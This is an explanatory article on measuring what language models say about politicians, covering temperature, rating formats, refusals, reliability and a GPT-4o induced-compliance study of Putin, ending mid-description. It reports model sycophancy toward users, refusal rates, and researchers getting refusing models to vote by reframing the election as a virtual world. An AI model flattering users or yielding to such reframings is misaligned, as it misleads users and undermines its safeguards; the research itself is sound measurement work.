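# Measuring what language models say about political figures, and how far their answers can be trusted when repeated

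## What it means for a language model to state an attitude

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since about 2023, researchers have been giving these models survey questions, including questions about politicians, and treating the replies as data. In the simplest version, a researcher prompts a model to rate a president from 1 (very unfavourable) to 7 (very favourable) and to reply with only the number. The model returns 3, then returns 4 when the researcher pastes the same question into a new conversation.

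The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, are the same in both conversations, and so is the question. Only the outcome of a random draw differs, so second thoughts or inattention can't explain the change in the model's answer the way they might explain a change in a person's.

### One question, seven probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters such as digits. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

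Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of 20 questions to show how much a model's answer can differ from looking up a stored one. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that last response, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, because it had not chosen one beforehand. (They acknowledge that a model that writes private notes before replying could commit to an object there.) In the same way, a model may contain no number for the president before someone asks for one.

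The question does determine the probability of each answer. Suppose the probabilities are those in the middle column below. All the figures are invented, and they leave out the small chance that the model declines to answer.

| Rating | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.15 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.40 | 0.268 |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.25 | 0.212 |
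| 5 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 0.134 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.085 |
| 7 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.042 |
| Mean | 3.23 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.73 | 1.18 | 1.56 |

The mean is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability, 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.40 and so on, which comes to 3.36. The variance is the sum of each rating's squared distance from 3.36, multiplied by the same probabilities, which comes to 1.39. The standard deviation, which measures the spread, is the square root of the variance, or 1.18.

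A run is a fresh conversation in which a researcher asks the question and records the answer. On these figures, a 3 followed by a 4 comes up one time in ten (0.40 × 0.25), and two runs produce different numbers about three times in four. So the change from 3 to 4 is no evidence that the underlying probabilities changed. Either number alone is a poor summary of how the model responds, and estimating the mean and spread takes many runs.

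### Temperature

The middle column has a label because most of these systems have an adjustable setting, called temperature, that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) give the rule for answer options, which is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2. The 0.40 for a rating of 3 becomes 0.16, the 0.25 for a rating of 4 becomes 0.0625, and the seven squares total 0.2592. The probability of a 3 is therefore 0.16 / 0.2592, or 0.617. The most likely answer has gained probability, nearly all the others have lost it, and the standard deviation has dropped from 1.18 to 0.73. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers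 3 every time.

Changing the temperature also shifts the mean. Abels and colleagues point out that on an ordered scale, a higher temperature tends to pull the average towards the middle, while a lower one concentrates the answers on the most likely option. Two teams could put the same question to the same model, one at temperature 0.5 and the other at 2, and report averages of 3.23 and 3.55. A reader might well mistake that gap for a finding. Abels and colleagues wanted to widen only the spread, because they were simulating human survey respondents, whose answers vary far more than a model's. So they multiplied each reweighted probability by a second factor, exp(βr), where r is the option's value on the scale, and chose β to restore the original mean.

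Real answers can be more lopsided than the invented ones. In an experiment in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), a model had to name the single best album, and it only ever named two. *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90 percent of the answers at temperature 0.8, 88 percent at 1.3 and 82 percent at 2.0. The rule for a single draw predicts a larger drop, to about 71 percent at 2.0. An exact match was unlikely because an album title takes several draws and the shares are counts from a limited number of runs.

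Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation in a model's answers, but it also makes a model with a 51 percent chance of answering 3 look exactly like one with a 99 percent chance. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, chose a temperature of 0.5 and four runs for this reason. They note that repeating a question at zero temperature returns essentially the same answer each time, so anyone who counts the repeats as separate observations will overstate the evidence.

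Researchers can no longer set the temperature for some of the strongest current models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires requests to omit the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, and developers cannot turn that reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also has developers omit temperature, and thinking is always on. The OpenAI guide also rules out requests for token probabilities when the model reasons. Abels and colleagues read their distributions directly from such probabilities, but a researcher working with GPT-6 Astra has to ask the question many times and count the answers.

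When a model reasons before giving a rating, the result depends on more than a single random draw. The model may first write hundreds of tokens, each drawn by chance, and the final digit depends on what they contain. For example, reasoning about the economy might make a 5 likely, while reasoning about a scandal might make a 2 likely. Many runs still produce a distribution across the ratings from 1 to 7, but much of the chance comes from the reasoning rather than the draw of the final digit.

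### What the rating is a rating of

A stated attitude is the evaluation of a person or issue that a model expresses when asked, whether or not it reflects an underlying attitude. The 3 and the 4 are both stated attitudes. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to these models, similarly uses a model's "values" or "personality" to mean systematic patterns in its responses that a test can detect, without claiming that the model has a genuine psychological state.

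An underlying attitude, unlike a stated one, would be a lasting evaluation that produces the model's answers and would appear again if the researcher asked in another way. The album experiment gives a small warning against inferring such an attitude from stated answers. The model mostly named *The Dark Side of the Moon* when it had to choose one best album, but generally put it third or fourth when the question was open and it gave several. Anyone who saw only the first result would have felt safe saying which album the model "prefers". Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoid this inference in politics. They gave models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, and they describe the results as measured placement, not as evidence of a hidden ideology. Whether models have opinions at all is also disputed, but researchers can count answers without settling that.

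A stated attitude also differs from a factual belief about the politician, because there is no right answer against which to check a rating of 3, as there is for the year she took office. Evaluations still depend on facts, however. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that names France as the reigning football World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. Such a model would rate a president on the record up to the date its training ended. If a researcher then supplied a news article and the rating fell, the model might simply be responding to information it had lacked.

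A model can also be told to answer in a role. If it is instructed to answer as a loyal member of the president's party, it will probably give a high number, which mostly reflects the instruction. In one of their comparisons, Abels and colleagues have the model answer as the average person from a given country, so its answer as an average Ghanaian is a guess about Ghanaians. Levy Yeyati and colleagues wanted to characterise the models themselves, so they gave no political identity in their main measurements and ran a separate exercise with five Argentine ones, from *peronista* to *libertario*.

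The line between a role and the model's own answer is not sharp. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the helpful assistant is itself a character, set up by the text the model is given or by later training, and that there is no authentic voice underneath. Their argument chiefly concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into commercial chatbots. Even so, it gives a good reason to describe a rating given without an assigned role as the default assistant's rating under a particular prompt. A researcher can measure that rating without deciding who, if anyone, is behind it.

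### Context, and starting without it

Context is all the text the model has before it when it answers, including its own earlier output. In a commercial chatbot, it usually begins with instructions from the company that the user never sees, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies. Every probability in the table depends on all of this text. A complaint about fuel prices three messages earlier can shift the model's rating of the president, and so can a glowing paragraph that the model itself wrote. This effect is central to a much-disputed 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him with the essay still in its context.

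A model's parameters do not change during a conversation, and a new conversation starts without the text of the old one, so normally nothing carries over. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, cleared the chat history before every question so that one answer could not influence the next. Levy Yeyati and colleagues likewise sent each of the 62 statements in their questionnaire as a separate request containing only the instructions and that statement. Otherwise, a model that had just agreed with one statement might have agreed with the next to stay consistent.

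Consumer chatbots now carry material from one conversation to another. With ChatGPT's chat-history setting on, OpenAI may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, even temporary chats, which stay out of the history, can draw on existing memories and custom instructions unless the user selects the unpersonalised version before the first message. Someone who has argued politics with the app for a month and then asks it to rate a president ten times therefore can't assume that the ratings are unaffected by those earlier conversations.

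### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well the test measures what it is meant to measure.

A measure can be reliable without being valid. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) examines models that read political texts and score the writer's attitude. The texts are of the kind that companies and other organisations submit to regulators and parliaments. Repeating the scoring can give nearly the same numbers, which shows that it is reliable. But a company writes to a regulator to achieve something, so its letter may be a poor guide to what anyone there privately thinks. The study found a pronounced gap between how well the scores repeated and how well they measured the underlying attitude.

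The same gap affects ratings of presidents. If a researcher sets the temperature to zero and collects a hundred identical 3s, reliability is near-perfect because that setting makes the model's answers nearly identical. The repeats don't show whether the 3 reflects a general evaluation of the president or a quirk of that particular question. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which covers survey questions about cultural values, accordingly treats its consistency test as a check on reliability only.

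Unstable scores are harder to interpret for language models than for people. Ye and colleagues explain that psychologists assume a person is fairly stable, so they attribute unstable scores to the questionnaire. With a model, the questionnaire may be flawed, but the model also varies by design, so researchers can't tell from an unstable score which of the two is responsible.

### Questionnaires for chatbots

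The idea of giving machines tests made for people goes back to the 1960s, when a researcher named Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests. Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers gave it political orientation tests and reported left-leaning results. Many more studies followed from 2023. Most took a survey written for humans, made the model pick one of the permitted answers, and treated that choice as its position. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) explains that this method is appealing because the questions already exist, the answer can be a single token, and the scale already has an interpretation. It also raises the objection that hardly anyone talks to a chatbot this way, so the forced choice may be a poor guide to the answers ordinary users get.

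Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, for 2,640 completed tests. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Scores varied little between retakes, with a standard deviation typically about 7 percent of the average score, even though he randomly changed the wording around each question. But one of the 11, the Nolan Test, classified most of the same models as centrist, and the consistency of the scores could not show which test was right.

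People care about the results because they expect the answers to reach voters. Rozado worries that chatbots are partly replacing search engines and Wikipedia, so a lean in one widely used model could influence many readers at once. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also worry that a lean could go unnoticed. Anyone can read a newspaper and judge its slant, but a company can serve English, Spanish and French speakers through the same product, and users cannot compare their answers with those given in a language they do not use. Outside audits could make that comparison, but so far they have been almost entirely in English.

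## Ways of asking a model about a public figure

The tests Rozado gave to 24 models in 2024 measured general political orientation. Researchers can't infer from a left-of-centre score how a model evaluates a particular senator, so they have to ask about the senator. They have mostly used the six formats below.

| Format | Sample question | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement scale | "The president is an effective leader." Answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). | The number, or 8 minus the number if the statement is hostile |
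| Feeling thermometer | Rate the president from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). | The number |
| Favourable or unfavourable | Is your opinion of the president favourable or unfavourable? | Share of favourable answers minus share of unfavourable ones |
| Forced choice | Vote for the president or for her opponent. | Share of runs that choose the president |
| Answer probabilities | Any closed question above | The probability of each permitted answer, read from the model |
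| Scored free text | Tell me about the president. | A second model labels each text −1, 0 or +1, and the researcher averages the labels |

### Scales and labels

An agreement scale puts an opinion into the prompt, which is a problem with models that tend to agree. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that models learn to go along with users because the people who compare their answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones. Such a model might agree that the president is an effective leader and also that she has let the country down. The standard remedy is to use equal numbers of friendly and hostile statements and reverse the scores on the hostile ones. Suppose a model would answer 4 to both statements on a seven-point scale, but agreeableness raises each answer to 5. The hostile item is reversed to 8 − 5 = 3, which brings the average back to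 4.

The feeling thermometer comes from surveys of people. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), for example, 0 means "extremely cold or unfavorable" and 100 means "extremely warm or favorable". The scale doesn't specify how a 60 differs from a 70, so two models could report the same evaluation with different numbers. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, had a similar problem with a numerical scale from authoritarian to libertarian. When they added an informal explanation of the scale, the scores for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders became much less variable. They also told GPT-4 to reply with only a score for Elizabeth Warren, and it returned "around −5 to −6", so even an exact instruction may not produce an exact number.

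Answers to a favourable-or-unfavourable question are easy to compare with opinion polls, but they don't show how strong the evaluation is. Every answer stays the same when approval goes from mild to intense, yet a tiny change near the middle can flip most of them.

### Biden or Trump

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) used a forced choice before the 2024 US presidential election. They asked 18 chatbot models to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, 100 times each, and reversed the order of the names in half the runs. Sixteen models chose Biden every time. Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, chose him 84 times.

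These models are old now, but the design shows the limits of a forced choice. The sixteen models that scored 100 can't be ranked against each other, because even a model with a 97 percent chance of choosing Biden would produce 100 votes out of 100 about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power 100 is 0.048). A forced choice also measures only relative preference. A model that would rate Biden 90 and Trump 85 on a feeling thermometer could vote exactly like one that would rate them 20 and 5.

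The order of the options can also affect the answer. Potter and colleagues tested three base models, which lack chatbot training. The base version of Llama 3 produced 15 votes for Trump, all in runs that listed him first. If the researchers had always listed Biden first, they would probably have recorded another unanimous vote for Biden.

GPT-4 Turbo, the Claude models and one other model refused the original request more than half the time. The researchers got them to vote by setting the election "in a virtual world". This changed the question, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompts might have influenced the votes.

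They therefore also asked open questions about the positive effects, negative effects and content of each candidate's policies on 45 topics. They ran each question ten times, which produced 48,600 answers. The answers about Biden's policies were more positive on average. For the neutral questions, a program that counts positive and negative words gave an average score of 0.300 for Biden and 0.117 for Trump. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an accurate summary of a policy on deportation or crime will contain negative words whatever the writer thinks of the policy. But the models also wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies, about 170 words compared with 147 for Trump's.

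In a separate experiment, 695 registered voters each had a five-exchange conversation with one of three models, and Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers had told the models to include their own subjective thoughts in every reply, so ordinary use might have a different effect.

### Reading the probabilities

Where a company allows it, a researcher can read the probability of each answer directly instead of asking the question repeatedly. This removes the noise from random draws, but the permitted answers may account for only part of the total probability. Suppose a model assigns 0.30 to "favourable", 0.10 to "unfavourable", and the remaining 0.60 to words such as "As" and "I", which might begin a refusal. Rescaling the two permitted answers gives 0.30 / 0.40, or 75 percent favourable. A reader given only that figure would not know that the two answers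 held just 40 percent of the probability.

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early model, on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats, then looked at the most likely next words after "Dr. Fauci is a". (Anthony Fauci was a leading US government adviser on Covid-19.) The Republican model's top word was "liar", at 3.0 percent, and the Democratic model's was "hero", at 10.4 percent. But the top five words together covered only 11 percent of the probability in the first model and 20 percent in the second, and some of them, such as "true" and "national", mean little until the sentence continues.

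For their main results, Jiang and colleagues turned 30 thermometer items from a 2020 survey of US voters into sentence openings and had each model complete every opening 1,000 times. A sentiment classifier, which labels text as negative, neutral or positive, scored each completion. With the best wording, the two models' average scores correctly predicted which party's voters felt warmer towards a person or group 97 percent of the time. With only the name as a prompt, accuracy fell to 85 percent.

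### Describing first, scoring afterwards

Asking a model for free text and then scoring it is closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots than asking for a rating or a forced choice. The largest study of this kind, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), covered 19 models and 3,991 public figures in the six official UN languages, using each model only in the languages it supported. The researchers first asked the model to "tell me about" the person. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model the description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

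They chose this procedure by testing different wordings and scales on 200 people at a time and keeping the version with the fewest invalid answers. The model often refused when asked for a moral evaluation in the first step. Starting a new conversation for the second step made refusals much less common, since the model no longer had to present the opinion as its own.

The scores varied with the language of the prompt and the origin of the model. American models prompted in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with progressive causes. Buyl and colleagues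 do not call these differences bias, because that would require a neutral point to measure from, and they doubt that one exists. The study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, as Dolan (2026) reported in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) asked 20 chatbot models for commentary on 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists. Each model received 15 prompts per figure, drawn at random from a list of neutral ones, for a total of 87,000 texts. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled every text's sentiment towards its subject as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). Most models wrote more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right.

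But the name may also affect the label the scorer gives. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took 450 sentences from news reports and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each. One sentence said the person had limited means but had helped solve a conflict. A reliable scorer would give it the same label whoever the person was. All seven models they tested, in all six languages, changed some labels when only the name changed. The models tended to give more positive labels to politicians on the left and in the centre, and more negative ones to those on the right and far right.

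GPT-4o mini was one of the seven, so some of the gap in Rozado's results could come from the scorer rather than the texts, and his design can't show how much. Similarly, Buyl and colleagues have each model score its own descriptions, so a low score could come from a hostile description or a hostile reading of a neutral one. They accept this and treat both as part of the model's position.

A researcher can reduce the problem by hiding the name from the scorer. Potter and colleagues replaced the candidates' names with "A" and "B" before scoring, after noticing that their refusal detector flagged answers about Trump more readily than answers about Biden. Elbouanani and colleagues found that replacing names with plausible invented ones reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Hiding the name doesn't help much if the text still identifies the person, for example by saying that A won the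 2016 election. Having people score a sample without knowing which model wrote it would be a useful check.

### Evaluation, prediction and placement

Asking a model to predict what the public thinks of a politician, or to place the politician on a left-right scale, also produces answers that look like evaluations.

Models can give very different answers about Santiago Abascal, the leader of Spain's radical-right party Vox, depending on what they are asked. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) asked an open OpenAI model 20 times to place him on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). It put him at 9, and its answers varied by no more than a point. They also cite a 2025 study of 14 models by Goyanes and colleagues, which found markedly negative sentiment towards him. In Spanish polls from 2022 to 2026, right-leaning respondents on average rated Abascal above the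 Socialist prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, while left-leaning respondents did the opposite. So a model could place Abascal at 9 out of 10, give him 20 out of 100 on a feeling thermometer, and correctly predict that many right-wing voters like him. These answers would be consistent, because the 9 describes his ideology and is not a sign of approval.

The three answers also need different checks. O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 score the ideology of members of the 2015–2017 US Senate, and the scores correlated highly with established measures based on roll-call votes, campaign donations and the senators' own words. A prediction of public opinion can be compared with a poll, but the model's own evaluation has no such outside standard.

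Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared models' predictions of Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's favourability with polls. They used answers from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which questioned a dozen models almost daily during the campaign. Each model had to predict what percentage of voters would call each candidate favourable or unfavourable in an exit poll. All nine model versions in the Harris comparison overestimated her favourability relative to five national polls. The median prediction was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points too high, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o went above 80 percent. The errors for Trump were smaller, usually 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Internet access did not reliably make the predictions more accurate.

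The models might have rated Harris highly on a feeling thermometer, but the study didn't include that question. Their error doesn't establish that they liked her, because a model trained on text in which Harris's supporters were overrepresented would make the same error whatever rating it gave her.

### Adding items together

Researchers often ask several questions about a politician and average the answers, partly because the oddities of any one question then matter less. The GPT-4o experiment, for instance, used four items about Putin. Before averaging, they usually check whether the items behave as though they measure the same thing, and the most common check is Cronbach's alpha, named after the psychologist Lee Cronbach. For k items, the formula is

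α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here is an invented example, in which a model rates a senator on three items from 1 to 7 in five separate runs.

| Run | Competent | Honest | Good leader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 12.5 |

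Each variance is the sum of squared distances from the column's mean, divided by four (one less than the number of runs). The item variances add up to 5.0, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.0/12.5), or 0.90. When items are unrelated, the variance of the totals about equals the sum of the item variances, so alpha is close to zero. Here the items rise and fall together, so the totals spread out much more. For comparison, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.82 for four statements about the risks of AI, answered by 1,800 Americans. Many researchers treat 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough.

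With models, alpha can be badly misleading in both directions. Suppose five runs of the same three items return 4, 4, 4; 4, 5, 4; 4, 4, 5; 5, 4, 4; and 4, 4, 4. No answer moves by more than a point, and most people would call these ratings very stable. Yet each item has a variance of 0.2 and the totals have a variance of 0.3, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 0.6/0.3), or −1.5. Alpha measures whether the items vary together, and here the only variation is noise. If the model gives identical answers in every run, the totals have zero variance and alpha is undefined.

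A high alpha is just as easy to misread. If the model answers all the items in one conversation, it may simply be staying consistent with its earlier answers. If half the runs follow a flattering essay and half follow a hostile one, any effect of the essays will move all the items together and push alpha up. More questions raise it too. Items with an average correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.56 if there are three of them and 0.84 if there are twelve. (This uses a version of the formula for items with equal variances.)

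Alpha also can't show that the items measure a single thing, or that it is the thing they were meant to measure. Ratings for "competent" and "powerful" might rise together for a dictator without either indicating whether the model's evaluation is favourable. Alpha doesn't show whether the model would give the same ratings next week, either.

Measures in different units have to be put on a common scale before they can be averaged. Rozado had four measures of political lean for each model, including the sentiment scores. For each measure, he subtracted the average across models from each model's result and divided by the standard deviation. He then took the mean of each model's four results. On the combined score, Google's Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least politically biased of the 20 chatbots and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most. He says it is uncertain what ranking a different mix of methods would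 have produced.

### Refusals, neutral answers and unreadable ones

All the scores so far require the model to answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate two senators from 1 to 7, in 100 runs each. For the first senator, it gives 60 ratings averaging 5.0 and refuses 40 times. For the second, it gives 95 ratings averaging 4.6 and refuses five times. The comparison depends heavily on how the researcher treats the refusals.

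| Treatment of refusals | First senator | Second senator |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5.00 | 4.60 |
| Count each as 4 | 4.60 | 4.57 |
| Count each as 1 | 3.40 | 4.42 |
| Count each as 7 | 5.80 | 4.72 |

Dropping the refusals puts the first senator well ahead, but this is safe only if refusals are unrelated to the rating the model would otherwise have given. If the model mostly refuses when it would have been harsh, and the 40 missing ratings would have averaged 2, the first senator's mean is 3.8 and the order reverses. Counting refusals as the midpoint treats declining to answer as lukewarm approval, even though it looks neutral. The last two rows show that the first senator's average could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.8, so we can't tell from these data who is ahead.

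Refusals depend on the politician and on whether the question asks about positive or negative effects. The models that Potter and colleagues tested refused to discuss the negative effects of Biden's policies 36 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Trump's. For positive effects, they refused 16 percent of the time for Biden and 21 percent for Trump. In the poll study by Parikh and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused to make predictions about Harris but not about Trump, so they left it out of the Harris comparison only. They warn that the models that do answer may not be typical.

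Discarding neutral answers as uninformative can make a model's mild lean look strong. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured whether models supported or opposed politicians' social media posts. GPT-5.6 supported 4 percent of posts from Russia's ruling bloc, opposed 17 percent, and did neither for the remaining 79 percent. If support counts as +1, opposition as −1 and neither as 0, the average across all posts is −0.13, a mild lean against the bloc. If only the posts on which it took a side count, the average is −0.62, which sounds like strong hostility. Both averages are correct, but readers need to know whether neutral answers were included.

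Models sometimes give an answer that doesn't fit the scale, such as a paragraph, two numbers or an option that doesn't exist. Parikh and colleagues took the midpoint when a model gave a range. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025), which compares the ideology of government agencies, let models answer freely and then used a second prompt to extract the choice, with "tie" as a permitted result. This loses fewer answers than demanding a single word at the start. It doesn't help when the model has written a balanced essay, and pressing it to pick a side then amounts to asking a new question.

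Timoneda avoids some of these problems by reporting whether a model answers and what position it takes as separate results. Unlike many studies, he also counts a reply as a refusal if it discusses the subject without taking a position. In his 7,500 conversations, Claude took a position on abortion with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. An average of Claude's stated positions on abortion would therefore describe its conversations with one small group of users.

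### How often current models decline

The best refusal figures for named politicians come from models of late 2024. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 model versions and classed 3.3 percent as refusals. A further 8.8 percent were too inaccurate to use, for example because the model had described someone else. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian. Gemini refused more often with its default safety filters on, but some of those refusals were error messages from the filters, so they don't show what the model would have written. Language can make an even bigger difference for a single leader. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Putin in Russian and 19 percent in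 English.

Describing a politician is an easier request than rating one, so the 3.3 percent refusal rate is probably too low for ratings. Studies of 2026 models have measured refusals on political issues and requests instead. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested even-handedness and found refusal rates of 1 percent for GPT-5.5, 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 percent for Grok 4.3. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which gave models a biography of the user, recorded first-attempt refusal rates of 2.4 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 17.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers then reran the refused prompts. Reruns fill the gaps in the data, but if a model refuses more often when its answer would be negative, they will bias the results just as dropping the refusals would.

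Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in three of these studies, and its refusal rate depended heavily on the task. It refused 8 percent of requests in the even-handedness test. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reported a similar 8.8 percent when a user asked for its opinion directly, and no more than 1 percent for any model when the user argued a point. But in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), it refused 83.6 percent of the items in a Swiss voting questionnaire. None of these figures can be used as the refusal rate for a new question about a politician. A researcher has to measure that rate separately for each politician, in a small trial with the same wording, language and model as the planned study.

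## Comparing ratings before and after a manipulation: GPT-4o and Putin

If a model will answer questions about a politician, a researcher can test whether a manipulation changes its rating of that politician. The manipulation might be a news article, an argument from the user or an essay that the model writes itself. Researchers can measure the effect in two basic ways, which can give different results for the same model.

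### Asking twice or asking separately

An obvious way to measure a manipulation's effect is to ask for a rating, introduce the manipulation, and ask again in the same conversation, so that every run has a rating from before and after. But the first rating is still in the context and can anchor the second. Suppose a model gives a president an average of 3.4 in fresh conversations and 4.4 in fresh conversations that begin with a flattering article. If it has already written "3", its rating after the article may average only 3.6, because people who rate the same politician twice usually stay close to their first number. Asking again can also make the model more likely to change its rating, by suggesting that the asker wants a different answer. A researcher who uses this design should also run some control conversations with irrelevant text between the two questions.

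*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) takes this approach with yes-or-no questions. The researchers ask the model a question, show it a series of persuasive messages, and count how often it reverses its answer. They acknowledge that a rating scale could capture finer shifts. A count of reversals also needs a baseline, because a model that says yes 60 percent of the time will contradict itself in 48 percent of pairs of independent answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) without any persuasion. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a shift rate of 72.7 percent for GPT-5's stated beliefs when the persuader supplied relevant facts. How much of that shift is due to persuasion depends on how often GPT-5 changes its answers without it.

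The other way is to compare separate conversations, some with the manipulation and some without. The conversations without it form a control group, and their average rating serves as the "before" rating. With people, this takes large groups, since one group may happen to contain more of the president's supporters. Every new conversation with a model starts from the same parameters, so the groups begin alike unless the company changes the model or its hidden instructions during the experiment. Separate conversations are therefore the better design for most purposes, and the GPT-4o experiment used them.

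### The human experiment it copies

Psychologists call the method induced compliance. A researcher gets people to argue for a position they oppose, usually by asking politely, and then asks for their own opinion. For example, someone who dislikes single-payer healthcare might write an essay in favour of it because the researcher needs more essays on that side. In many experiments, people's opinions have moved towards the position they argued for, even though writing an essay as a favour is not a rational reason to change their minds.

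The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. He argued that people are uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their opinions, and that they can relieve the discomfort by changing their opinions. The writer has little conflict to resolve if her boss ordered her to write the essay, because the order explains why she wrote it. But if she feels that she chose to write it, she has to reconcile it with her opinion. As this predicts, experiments on people find larger shifts in opinion when participants feel they chose freely, and sometimes find shifts only then.

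The essay has to go against the writer's view, so researchers often measure that view first. *Not for All the Tea in China!*, for example, asked 180 Americans to rate George W. Bush and Barack Obama and to say which had been the better president, then used the second answer to decide which essay would conflict with each person's opinion. These studies can be small. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* included an experiment with essays about animal testing that had a final sample of 44 students.

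### 1,050 conversations about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-4o in October and November 2024, using the ordinary ChatGPT website with memory turned off.

Study 1 had 150 runs. In 50 of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that they were collecting essays about Vladimir Putin for a future study. They said it could freely choose whether to present him as a good or bad leader, and that they already had some negative essays and needed positive ones. In another 50 runs, they reversed the request and asked for negative essays. The last 50 were the control group, in which the model wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve). Each prompt asked for about 600 words.

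The next message was the same in every run. It announced an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the previous one, but to give its "true perceptions" of Putin. The researchers hoped this would stop GPT-4o from simply giving the rating it thought they wanted. Then came four questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7:

- how good a leader Putin is overall
- how positive or negative he is for Russia
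- how effective his economic policies have been
- how visionary or short-sighted he is

ChatGPT lets users edit a message and rerun the conversation from that point. The researchers used this to ask each question separately, so the essay was in the context every time but the other three ratings never were. (Cronbach's alpha for the four items was 0.84 in Study 1 and 0.79 in Study 2, though the effect of the essays helps to push it up.)

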